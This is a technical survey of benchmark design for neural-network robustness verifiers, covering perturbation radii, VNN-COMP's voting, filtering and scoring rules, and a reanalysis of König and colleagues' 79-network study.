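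The perturbation radius should be small enough that the correct answer does not change, because otherwise a network that changes its answer may not be making a mistake. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows that 16/255, which had become a common radius on the ImageNet photograph collection, can be too large. In one photograph of a bobsled, an attack within that radius erased the curb beside the sled and added faint images to the white background.

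Other ways of choosing ε also have problems. König and colleagues focused on ε = 0.012, about three brightness steps, because it is in the middle of the range commonly used in earlier papers, so any bias in those papers carries over. In the competition's power-grid family, the proposers adjusted the perturbation size according to whether a simple search easily found a counterexample, so the radius depends on how hard the instance is. Bosman and colleagues point out that a fixed radius requires an expert to specify an acceptable change, and that this knowledge may not be available. A designer without it can include several radii and report each separately, so that users can find the results for the radius closest to the disturbance in their own application.

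### Pixel changes and real disturbances

The usual box contains every combination of small pixel changes, and the property must hold for the worst of them. For a linear margin μ(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, the worst change lowers the margin by

ε · Σ|w_i|

A worst-case perturbation of size ε can move every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the classification margin. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, such a change can shift many weak features in the harmful direction at once. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01. At ε = 8/255, the worst change lowers the margin by 0.246. If each pixel instead moves by ε in a random direction, the margin typically changes by 0.0088, which is 28 times less. If every pixel becomes brighter by ε, the effects cancel and the margin stays the same. A radius that matches the size of sensor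 noise is therefore a much stricter test than the noise itself.

The box also leaves out many realistic changes. Rotating an image slightly can change some pixels by far more than 8/255. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that small geometric transformations can produce adversarial examples and that distances of this kind measure visual similarity poorly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) still defends using these distances, arguing that a network that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although withstanding small pixel changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand those attacks.

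That argument is about networks, but a benchmark of verifiers needs instances of realistic hardness. König and colleagues expect their findings to apply broadly because most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness problems. But a translated instance may be easier or harder than a typical image instance. A designer can check this by including realistic disturbances directly. One competition family connects an image generator to an MNIST classifier, and the allowed inputs are settings that shear (slant) the digit. The verifier then has to bound the generator as well as the classifier, a source of hardness that is absent when the instance only changes pixels.

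## How the annual verification competition collects, filters and scores instances

Many of the families described so far come from VNN-COMP. Its organisers invite volunteers to propose families, let the competing teams vote on the proposals, and run the verifiers on the resulting families. In 2026 this process produced 30 families with 3,618 instances. The organisers do not sample instances from any defined population.

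### Proposals, discussion and the vote

People can propose benchmark families without entering a verifier. In 2026 the proposers included an aerospace company, a group of power-grid researchers and several teams that build verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven of the 24 families in the main track. According to Ladner and colleagues, people proposed and discussed families on GitHub from April to June, and eleven teams submitted 13 verifiers by mid-July.

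The competing teams then vote on the proposed families. A family enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. Each track has its own ranking. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reports 12 regular and 8 extended families in the system's first year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 16 and 9 for the following year. The 2026 figures were 24 and 6. Every family got at least one vote in 2024 and 2026, so none was rejected in those years.

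Teams have a reason to vote for families that their own verifiers can read and solve. Four of the six extended families in 2026 existed only in a new version of the file format, and only six of the 13 verifiers scored any points in that track. The regular track therefore probably leans towards problems that existing tools support, as the research literature does. The traffic-sign family is an exception, because it entered the regular track although only three verifiers solved any of it.

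The organisers also advise proposers on hardness. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, a family should ideally be "not so hard that none of the instances can be solved" by any entrant, and "not so easy that every tool can solve all of them". This advice is meant to help separate verifiers and doesn't address whether instances match real use. Both conditions are easy to meet, because it is enough for one verifier to solve one instance and another to miss one. All 24 regular families met them in 2026.

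Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also work on a verifier that competed. The organisers publish the instances, the results and the scoring scripts, so outsiders can recompute the ranking or rank the verifiers another way.

### What the six-hour cap forces proposers to trade

The time limits in a family can total at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. A proposer can divide this among 1,080 instances at 20 seconds each, as in safeNLP, or 60 instances at 360 seconds each, as in Challenging Certified Training. The last column of the table gives the standard error of a 50% solve rate, assuming the instances are a random sample.

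| Family | Instances | Average time limit | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 1.5 points |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 3.7 points |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 360 s | 6.5 points |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 7.5 points |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 1,200 s | 11.8 points |

A large family measures the solve rate precisely, but only for instances that a verifier can settle quickly, while a small family allows long searches but gives a noisy result. The better choice depends on how running times are spread. On the small CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen, König and Hoos studied, verifiers solved few more instances after the first ten seconds. For a network like that, a proposer should choose many short runs to measure the solve rate precisely, but needs long runs to reward better search, and most of those will end in timeouts.

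The right time limit also changes as verifiers improve. When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu instances, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within the 116-second limit, and PyRAT solved each of the first 46 in less than three seconds. The same time budget could now cover many more instances of this kind, or harder ones.

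The cap exists because the organisers pay for the computing. The time limits of all 30 families add up to 147.5 hours. At about three dollars an hour, the price of the competition's cloud machines in 2022, running one verifier that timed out on every instance would cost about $440, and running 13 would cost about $5,800. The organisers do not seem to enforce the cap strictly, since the limits totalled 15 hours for Linearizenn and 11.5 for the power-grid family.

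### Filtering out easy instances

With so little time available, proposers often run a quick method on their candidates and drop the instances it settles. The α,β-CROWN team did this for its vision transformers and for its networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The rules differed:

| | Vision transformers | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops images proved robust by | a basic CROWN-like method | basic CROWN |
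| Images with a known counterexample | drops those broken by an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts | keeps some, about 18% of the set |
| Final set | 100 random images for each of two networks | 100 random images for each of two networks |
| Time limit | 100 s | 100 s |

Filtering makes the set more diverse by filling it with instances from the difficult middle range, but it also makes the set unrepresentative of the original images. Suppose that basic CROWN proves 70% of a network's images robust and an attack breaks 20%. The transformer rule keeps only the remaining 10%. A verifier that solves 60% of the filtered set, and everything the filter removed, solves 96% of the original images (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6). A reader who expected a 60% solve rate in use would be far too pessimistic.

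Filtering also changes the mix of answers. In the same example, dropping only the proved images would raise the share with a known counterexample from 20% to 67%. A proposer can then set that share at any level by choosing among the remaining images, so the 18% in the CIFAR-100 family does not estimate how often those networks fail.

Readers could undo the distortion by weighting if they knew how many images each filter removed. The description of the transformer family doesn't include these counts, although the proposers must have had them when they built the set.

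#### When the filter resembles a competitor

A filter built on one method also treats verifiers unequally. Suppose methods C and D each prove 60 of 100 images robust, and 50 of those images are the same. If the proposer drops every image that C proves robust, 40 images remain, of which C proves none and D proves 10. Filtering with D reverses this result, even though the two methods perform equally well on the full set.

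The 2026 results show the handicap clearly. SuperSimple, whose proofs come from CROWN and a tuned version of it, found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet, a family with a similar filter, but proved nothing in either. NNV, which mostly tracks sets of possible values through the network instead, had 93 and 80 instances counted as proved. (NNV also has a mode with only probabilistic guarantees, so some of these may not be full proofs.)

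The filter could hurt or help α,β-CROWN. The tool loses the easy points that its basic bounds would have earned, but its developers have spent years on the instances that basic CROWN leaves undecided, and the filtered set consists largely of such instances. A proposer could reduce both effects by dropping an instance only when several unrelated methods solve it quickly, which is close to how the SAT Challenge defined "easy".

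### Points, penalties and scaling

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is sat or unsat, and a wrong one costs 150. A timeout, an error or an "unknown" earns nothing. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, raised the penalty from 100 to 150 and dropped a bonus for speed. If verifier V gives c correct and w wrong answers on family f, its points are

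P_f(V) = 10c − 150w

The organisers then scale each family so that the best verifier gets 100, count negative totals as zero, and add up the families:

Score(V) = Σ_f 100 · max(0, P_f(V)) / (the highest P_f of any verifier)

If the best verifier solves all n instances in a family, each correct answer is worth 100/n points. A correct answer is then worth 1.67 points in a family of 60 and 0.093 in a family of 1,080, so one instance in the small family counts 18 times as much. The ratio grows when the small family is hard. The best verifier solved only 38 of the 60 instances in Challenging Certified Training, so each correct answer there was worth 2.63 points, 28 times as much as one in safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances. In cersyve, which has 12 instances, each correct answer was worth 8.33 points.

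Scaling prevents safeNLP, which has 32% of the regular instances, from deciding the ranking. The total resembles the earlier equal-groups score E(V), with families in place of hardness groups. In both scores, the weights were not chosen to reflect how often users meet each kind of problem.

Giving 10 points for every correct answer makes easy instances count as much as hard ones. In 2021, a sat instance that a simple attack could solve was worth only 1 point. SuperSimple's search found all 662 known counterexamples in safeNLP, so each would presumably have been worth 1 point under the old rule. SuperSimple's score on the family would then have been 47 instead of 76, because the verifiers ahead of it had more proofs.

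#### What a wrong answer costs

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. On soundnessbench, α,β-CROWN scored 440 points with 59 correct answers and one wrong one. Vibecheck beat it with 530 points from 53 correct answers and no wrong ones. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but the organisers counted 86 other answers as wrong, so it scored zero on that family. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89 on safeNLP and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

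The penalty only works if someone can expose the mistake. The organisers usually don't know the ground truth, so they accept an unsat answer unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. Let q be the chance that one does. A verifier that has run out of ideas gains on average by answering unsat anyway if

10(1 − q) − 150q > 0

which means q < 1/16, or about 6%. If a family contains no counterexamples that the entrants can find, q is zero and guessing always pays. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* warns of this and suggests requiring some sat instances in every family. In 2026, no verifier found a counterexample in four of the regular families (NN4Sys, VGGNet16, YOLO and the vision transformers), which have 484 instances between them.

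This matters for the vision transformer results. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200 instances and won the family, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123 proofs. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. All 200 of ACT's answers on the transformers may be right, but the filter had removed the images most likely to reveal an error, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that the family may not expose wrong answers. The concern has a precedent in Marabou, which came second in the 2023 competition. The α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competing version could give wrong answers on these same transformers.

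Keeping some easy sat instances, as in CIFAR-100, only partly solves the problem. It penalizes a verifier that answers unsat on every instance, which would have scored −3,280 points on that family. But a verifier that first ran a good attack, found all 33 known counterexamples, and then answered unsat on everything else would have scored the full 2,000. Catching it requires counterexamples that attacks miss, and soundnessbench is an attempt to supply them.

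#### Answers at the boundary

Rounding can decide whether a counterexample is valid when an instance is close to the critical radius. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification, which could turn an unsat instance into a sat one. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the sat answer still earns full points, but it doesn't count against verifiers that answered unsat.

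Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened. In an extended family of 50 instances on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 unsat answers, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 sat answers. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance was credited as both unsat and sat. The effect on the ranking was tiny, but a designer who collects instances near the critical radius should expect more such cases.

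### What separated the verifiers in 2026

The table shows the top seven verifiers in the regular track, which has 3,373 instances in 24 families.

| Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Families with at least one solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 24 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 22 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 19 |
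| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 13 or more |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 11 |

The overall ranking favors tools that can handle many benchmark families. Bright did at least as well as NNV on all 11 families it could handle, and solved more instances in total, but finished two places lower because NNV scored on eight more families. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* acknowledges this bias and defends it as an incentive to build tools that people can easily apply to new problems. The ranking suits a user with many kinds of network, but someone who only verifies the kinds that Bright supports would learn more from comparing scores on those families.

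The top two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 families, so those families didn't affect the gap between them. Of the 65-point gap, 38.9 points came from the traffic sign family, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22, and no verifier proved any instance robust. That family's 45 instances use only nine images. Without it, α,β-CROWN would still have won by 26.5 points.

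Each verifier's scores vary widely between families. PyRAT, in third place, scored 100 on five families and 2.8 on the traffic signs. Even α,β-CROWN solved only about 62% of the vision transformer instances and 63% of those in Challenging Certified Training, while solving every instance in 13 other families.

#### How many instances were too easy or too hard

SuperSimple's developer entered it partly to provide a rough measure of how many instances are easy. It solved 1,551 regular instances, or 46%, without splitting. Ladner and colleagues suggest that a family is of limited value for measuring progress if SuperSimple solves nearly all of it. By that standard, malbeware is of limited value and the CORA family nearly so, since SuperSimple solved 147 CORA instances and the best verifiers solved 152. In three other families (Collins RUL CNN, linearizenn and the sheared digits), at least six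 verifiers solved every instance. Those three families contain only 194 instances but account for an eighth of the available score.

Few instances went unsolved by every verifier. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances (6%) unsolved. ACT answered unsat on 77 of these, but those answers are disputed. Most of the other 132 are in CIFAR-100 (40), the CORA family (28), TinyImageNet (23) and Challenging Certified Training (22).

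Therefore, α,β-CROWN solved at least 1,613 instances (48%) that SuperSimple did not. This share is much larger than the roughly 10% of instances that were informative for clasp in the answer set programming competitions, although the two measures differ. These instances help distinguish a strong verifier from a minimal one, but they are much less useful for distinguishing the two strongest verifiers, whose totals differ by only 56 instances.

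#### Did the proposers' own families help them?

Since the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven regular families, one can compare average scores on those seven with the averages on the other 17.

| Verifier | α,β-CROWN team's 7 families | Other 17 families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN lost all its missing points on its own team's families, and Vibecheck did slightly better there. But PyRAT and NeuralSAT were much further behind on those seven than on the rest. This could mean that the families favour the methods α,β-CROWN uses, some of which Vibecheck also adopted, or simply that they are harder. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the order of the top four stays the same if the seven families are left out.

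### Tuning to known families

Teams see the benchmark families before they submit their verifiers, so they can tune their tools to those families. To limit this, the organisers ask proposers to include a program that generates instances from a random seed, according to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* site. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams had to choose their parameters before the final test sets became public.

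A new seed typically changes the images but not the networks, and in ACAS Xu the networks and properties are both fixed. The rules have explicitly allowed teams to choose different settings for each family, and in practice teams could do so for each network. In 2023, NNV's developers used one approach for every family, but by 2026 they were choosing a method for each. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and tells people to use the main version for any other purpose, but NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning.

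A competition score therefore reflects both the verifier and the skill of the experts who configured it. Someone who runs the same verifier on a new network may get much worse results, because the settings matter a great deal and are hard to choose without knowing the verifier well.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a competitive verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak published an account of the work in July 2026. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including tuned linear bounds and integer programming, with a fast branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It scored 2278.6, while nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, scored 489.3. However, nnenum ran without a graphics processor and solved instances in only about half of the families.

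Public families suit this way of working because a programming agent can make a change, run the instances, and keep whatever raises the score. Vibecheck's second place doesn't show how well it would perform on unfamiliar networks. It scored an encouraging 76, 98, 100 and 100 on the four extended families in the new file format, but those families were also public before the submission deadline.

Tuning also makes it hard to measure progress from year to year, because a verifier adjusted to one year's families may do poorly on another's for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions reduce tuning and reserve some scored families for tracking progress. They have also released the evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers, which makes both participation and tuning easier.

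*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* proposes generating random networks as well as random properties. Proposers could train several networks that differ only in their seed, publish some, and keep the others for the final run. Le and Cao's results suggest that the hidden networks could differ considerably in how many images a verifier can prove robust, so each family would need several of them. Teams could still tune their verifiers to the architecture and the data, but not to the particular networks used for scoring.

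## The 79-network study: what a larger and more varied set changed

König and colleagues ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 published networks, whereas teams in VNN-COMP can tune their verifiers to known families. In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN dominated the other verifiers that use a graphics processor (GPU), but on the CIFAR-10 networks in the study, it solved fewer instances than BaDNB. König and colleagues think the size and diversity of their benchmark most likely explain the difference. However, the line-up of verifiers, their settings and the mix of answers also changed, and most failures of the GPU verifiers were software errors.

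### How the study chose networks and verifiers

The benchmark has 41 networks trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. König and colleagues sampled 100 images for each network and checked robustness at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, for a total of 71,100 instances. Their main analysis covers the 7,900 instances at ε = 0.012.

König and colleagues tested only complete verifiers that had either placed in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition or worked with DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each verifier's input format. BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each ran on one CPU core with 3 GB of memory. BaDNB, MN-BaB and β-CROWN (the study's name for α,β-CROWN) ran on a GPU. Every verifier had an hour per instance. The researchers kept the default settings to find out what a practitioner would get from the tools without expert help. The experiments took about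 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The 79-network study argued that its benchmark was representative because every network came from published verification work, and diverse because the networks differed in size, activation functions and types of layer. It defines both aims in terms of hardness, but it selected networks by origin and architecture without first measuring hardness.

The networks are also less varied than one might expect from a set of 79. According to the study's list, 60 come from the repository of ERAN, a toolkit that MN-BaB has superseded. Thirty-six networks use one of two architectures and differ in data set, activation function and training. They include all 24 networks that use Tanh or Sigmoid, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. Five CIFAR-10 networks appear in both an original and a "simplified" version. Training methods vary more. Ordinary training was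 used for 38 networks, adversarial training for 26, and training meant to make robustness provable for 15.

### Measuring what a verifier adds to the others

Besides counting solved instances, König and colleagues computed marginal contributions and Shapley values, the two portfolio measures that Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves within the time limit, the marginal contribution of verifier v is

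MC_v = s(V) − s(V without v)

The Shapley value averages v's gain over all n! orders in which n verifiers can join:

φ_v = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [s(verifiers before v, plus v) − s(verifiers before v)]

Suppose X solves ten instances and Y solves eight of the same ten. If X joins first, it adds ten and Y adds nothing. If Y joins first, it adds eight and X adds two. The Shapley values are therefore (10 + 2)/2 = 6 for X and (0 + 8)/2 = 4 for Y. Now suppose instead that one of Y's eight instances is one that X can't solve:

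| | Marginal contributions of X and Y | As shares | Shapley values of X and Y | As shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X solves everything Y solves | 2 and 0 | 100% and 0% | 6 and 4 | 60% and 40% |
| Y solves one instance that X misses | 3 and 1 | 75% and 25% | 6.5 and 4.5 | 59% and 41% |

Y's Shapley share is about 40% in both cases, so a verifier can have a large share without adding anything to the best one. The share of marginal contributions distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show how large the contributions are, since Y's 25% is a single instance. König and colleagues mostly discuss shares, so it helps to look at the absolute counts in their appendix.

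### A different leader on each data set

The table gives the results at ε = 0.012 for the ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances for each data set. König and colleagues calculated marginal contributions separately for the CPU and GPU groups.

| Verifier | MNIST, solved | MNIST, marginal contribution | CIFAR-10, solved | CIFAR-10, marginal contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
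| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| **Any GPU verifier** | **2,308** | | **2,364** | |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| **Any CPU verifier** | **1,913** | | **972** | |

β-CROWN solved almost twice as many MNIST instances as BaDNB, while BaDNB solved 504 more on CIFAR-10. A benchmark designer could therefore decide which one wins through the mix of data sets alone. If a share m of the instances comes from the MNIST part, β-CROWN solves 89.9% · m + 73.1% · (1 − m) of the benchmark, and BaDNB solves 47.5% · m + 93.3% · (1 − m). The two are equal when m is about 0.32. β-CROWN wins if more than a third of the instances are from MNIST, and BaDNB wins if fewer than 30% are.

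Within each data set, the GPU verifiers complement one another much less. Adding the other two verifiers solves 61 more instances than β-CROWN alone on MNIST, and 32 more than BaDNB alone on CIFAR-10. MN-BaB has 69% of the total marginal contribution on MNIST, but that is 18 instances out of 2,500.

A practitioner could get most of the benefit of choosing a verifier for each instance by using β-CROWN for MNIST and BaDNB for CIFAR-10. β-CROWN alone solves 4,075 of the 5,000 instances across the two data sets, and the three GPU verifiers together solve 4,672. Choosing by data set solves 4,579, which is 504 more than β-CROWN alone and 84% of the possible gain.

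The CPU results are similar, although here König and colleagues also checked what a portfolio would achieve in the same total time as a single verifier. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum with half an hour each solve 1,817 instances, 1% more than the 1,799 that VeriNet solves in a full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solve 963, 5% more than the 915 that Neurify solves alone.

### Most GPU failures were errors

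A verifier can fail because an instance is hard, or because the software can't process the network. König and colleagues recorded timeouts and memory failures separately from "miscellaneous" errors, most of which were undefined and difficult to resolve without knowing the verifier well. For the GPU verifiers on ReLU networks, the counts were:

| Verifier | MNIST, errors | MNIST, timeouts or memory | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, timeouts or memory |
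| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaDNB | 1,312 | 0 | 266 | 0 |
| β-CROWN | 251 | 2 | 752 | 20 |
| MN-BaB | 301 | 96 | 930 | 31 |

(With the solved instances, the CIFAR-10 counts add up to about 2,600 instead of 2,500, so some of them must be slightly wrong.)

All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on MNIST were errors. König and colleagues attribute them to unsupported network structures or other, unspecified technical reasons, so some may not have been file-format problems. Each GPU verifier solved at least 95% of the instances it ran on without such an error. The ranking therefore mainly reflects which networks each verifier could process.

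The CPU verifiers had similar trouble. Neurify accepts only images stored with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST instances it left unsolved came from networks that take three-dimensional input. On CIFAR-10, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each returned errors on 1,400 instances, the same number that 14 networks produce. König and colleagues note that some errors might disappear if users ran these verifiers directly instead of through DNNV. On MNIST, by contrast, all 746 of nnenum's failures happened because it ran out of memory. Raising its limit from 3 GB to 30 GB turned most of them into timeouts.

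Support for other activation functions was even worse. On the MNIST networks with Tanh, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances, β-CROWN solved 319, and MN-BaB returned an error on every one. β-CROWN's 281 failures were also all errors, so its lower score doesn't show that its method is weaker on Tanh.

A crash is as bad as a timeout for someone who wants to use a tool as it comes, and the study's ranking properly accounts for this. The ranking is less informative for comparing methods, and it becomes outdated quickly because developers can fix errors without improving the algorithm.

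#### Few instances of medium hardness

A side experiment in the study shows how little the time limit mattered. To compare CPU and GPU verifiers at equal cost, König and colleagues used cloud prices of $0.0464 an hour for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for a GPU machine. They then divided the GPU verifiers' one-hour time limit by the price ratio, 46.9, which left about 77 seconds per instance.

| Verifier | MNIST, one hour | MNIST, 77 seconds | CIFAR-10, one hour | CIFAR-10, 77 seconds |
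| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |

β-CROWN lost only 11 of its 4,075 solved instances. Even BaDNB, which lost the most, kept 95% of its CIFAR-10 results. For these verifiers, then, the benchmark has few instances that take between a minute and an hour, so it doesn't cover the wide range of hardness that König and colleagues' own definition of diversity requires. Varying the architecture did not produce that range by itself.

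The price ratio depends heavily on how the CPU verifiers run. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, a CPU-only version of the study published by König, Bosman and colleagues in 2023, put the price of a GPU machine with 32 cores at only 1.4 times that of an equivalent CPU machine. The later ratio is much larger because each CPU verifier used a single core. A verifier that can use all 32 cores for one instance would need a different comparison, so König and colleagues present theirs only as an illustration.

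### MNIST mostly tested proofs, CIFAR-10 mostly tested search

The two data sets also tested different skills. Of the instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, 2,180 out of 2,308 (94%) were unsat on MNIST, while 2,262 out of 2,364 (96%) were sat on CIFAR-10. A verifier could therefore do well on CIFAR-10 by finding counterexamples, even if it could rarely prove robustness.

König and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the unsat instances. On MNIST the order barely changed, except that nnenum moved just ahead of VeriNet. On CIFAR-10 it changed considerably:

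| Verifier | All solved CIFAR-10 instances | Rank | Unsat only | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaDNB | 2,217 | 1 | 86 | 1 |
| β-CROWN | 1,819 | 2 | 61 | 2 |
| MN-BaB | 1,622 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Neurify | 915 | 4 | 20 | 4 (tied) |
| VeriNet | 841 | 5 | 20 | 4 (tied) |
| Marabou | 400 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| BaBSB | 307 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| nnenum | 76 | 8 | 26 | 3 |

The verifier nnenum moved from last place to third, MN-BaB dropped from third to sixth, and BaDNB's lead over β-CROWN shrank from 398 instances to 25. These counts are too small to rank the lower places reliably, since a single network contributes up to 100 instances, but they show how heavily the overall order depended on the sat instances.

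The large share of sat instances is partly due to using the same radius everywhere. At ε = 0.012, most of the CIFAR-10 instances had a counterexample, while most of the MNIST instances were robust. Competition families usually exclude misclassified images, but the study's description of its sampling doesn't mention doing this, so some of the sat instances may be misclassified images, which need no search for a counterexample.

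The number of proofs is also somewhat uncertain. König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree about an instance, and that the study treated such instances as unsat because some verifiers don't return counterexamples by default. A wrong unsat answer could therefore count as a proof.

### How the radius changed the results

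With all nine radii, β-CROWN still solved the most instances of any GPU verifier on MNIST (18,955 of 22,500), and BaDNB still solved the most on CIFAR-10 (21,438). Using all the radii did change which verifiers added the most to the others.

| Verifier, on MNIST | Marginal contribution at ε = 0.012 | Marginal contribution over nine radii |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 8 | 287 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 18 | 110 |
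| β-CROWN (GPU) | 0 | 6 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 20 | 784 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 16 | 411 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 18 | 288 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 26 | 212 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 23 | 103 |

At ε = 0.012, the five CPU verifiers had nearly equal marginal contributions. Over all nine radii, Marabou's marginal contribution was almost twice as large as VeriNet's, although Marabou solved far fewer instances (9,457 against 15,800). Marabou solved far fewer instances than most of the other CPU verifiers at small radii, but matched or beat them at large ones. A designer who tested only the main radius would have little reason to include Marabou in a portfolio.

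On CIFAR-10, the shares of marginal contribution hardly changed with the radius. One likely reason is that the mix of sat and unsat answers also hardly changed. About 4% of the CIFAR-10 instances that BaDNB solved at ε = 0.012 were unsat, and the figure over all nine radii was 5%. Adding radii makes a benchmark more varied only if the new radii change what the verifiers have to do. For these networks, a designer would probably need radii below 0.004, the smallest in the study, to get a balanced set.

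### Comparison with the 2022 competition

König and colleagues applied the same measures to the 2022 competition. They left out CGDTest, an incomplete verifier that had given many wrong answers. The table shows the three GPU verifiers that remained.

| Group of families | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | Solved only by β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex networks | 191 | 125 | 60 | 66 |
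| Convolutional and residual networks | 312 | 254 | 259 | 28 |
| Fully connected networks | 448 | 433 | 435 | 11 |

The marginal contributions of MN-BaB and VeriNet were zero in every group, although β-CROWN didn't solve everything they did. The results for individual instances in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* include three on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for which both MN-BaB and VeriNet found counterexamples and β-CROWN didn't. Neither gets a marginal contribution from these instances because, if one is removed, the other still solves all three.

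The reanalysis also appears to overstate how much Marabou, a CPU verifier, added. König and colleagues report that it solved 122 instances in the convolutional and residual group, 36 of which no other verifier solved. In the competition's tables, Marabou solved only 46 instances in that group, all from two families. β-CROWN solved 70 of 72 instances in one family and 26 of 30 in the other, so Marabou could have solved at most six that β-CROWN did not.

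König and colleagues point out that the competition used only 17 networks to test the local robustness of image classifiers, while they used 79. More networks give a verifier more chances to fail or excel, but at least three other differences could have produced the same result.

BaDNB, the verifier that beat β-CROWN on CIFAR-10, did not enter the 2022 competition, though the framework it belongs to had come third in 2021. β-CROWN and MN-BaB were the two verifiers that used a GPU in both comparisons, and β-CROWN solved more ReLU instances than MN-BaB on both of the study's data sets, as it had in the competition. The published counts imply that MN-BaB solved 53 MNIST instances that β-CROWN did not. All but two of β-CROWN's failures on MNIST were errors, so it returned an error on at least 51 of those 53 instances.

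In 2022, MN-BaB's team chose its verification modes by hand for each family or type of network. Tuning can speed up the search, but it also gives developers a chance to find and fix crashes on a network before the deadline. Since errors caused most of the GPU failures in the study, fixing crashes could matter more than speeding up the search.

Two of the competition's benchmark families selected instances in ways that favour verifiers that are good at difficult proofs. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet family excluded images that a standard attack could break and images that plain CROWN could prove robust. In oval21, two binary searches set a separate radius for each image so that no instance would be trivially sat or trivially unsat. Across all the competition's families, β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet found almost the same number of counterexamples (227, 227 and 228), but they proved 723, 585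 and 526 properties respectively. β-CROWN's lead came entirely from proofs, which were rare in the CIFAR-10 half of the study.

To separate the effect of the benchmark from that of the settings, someone would have to run the same versions of the verifiers in four combinations:

| | Competition instances | The 79 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tuned settings** | VNN-COMP 2022 | missing |
| **Default settings** | missing | König and colleagues |

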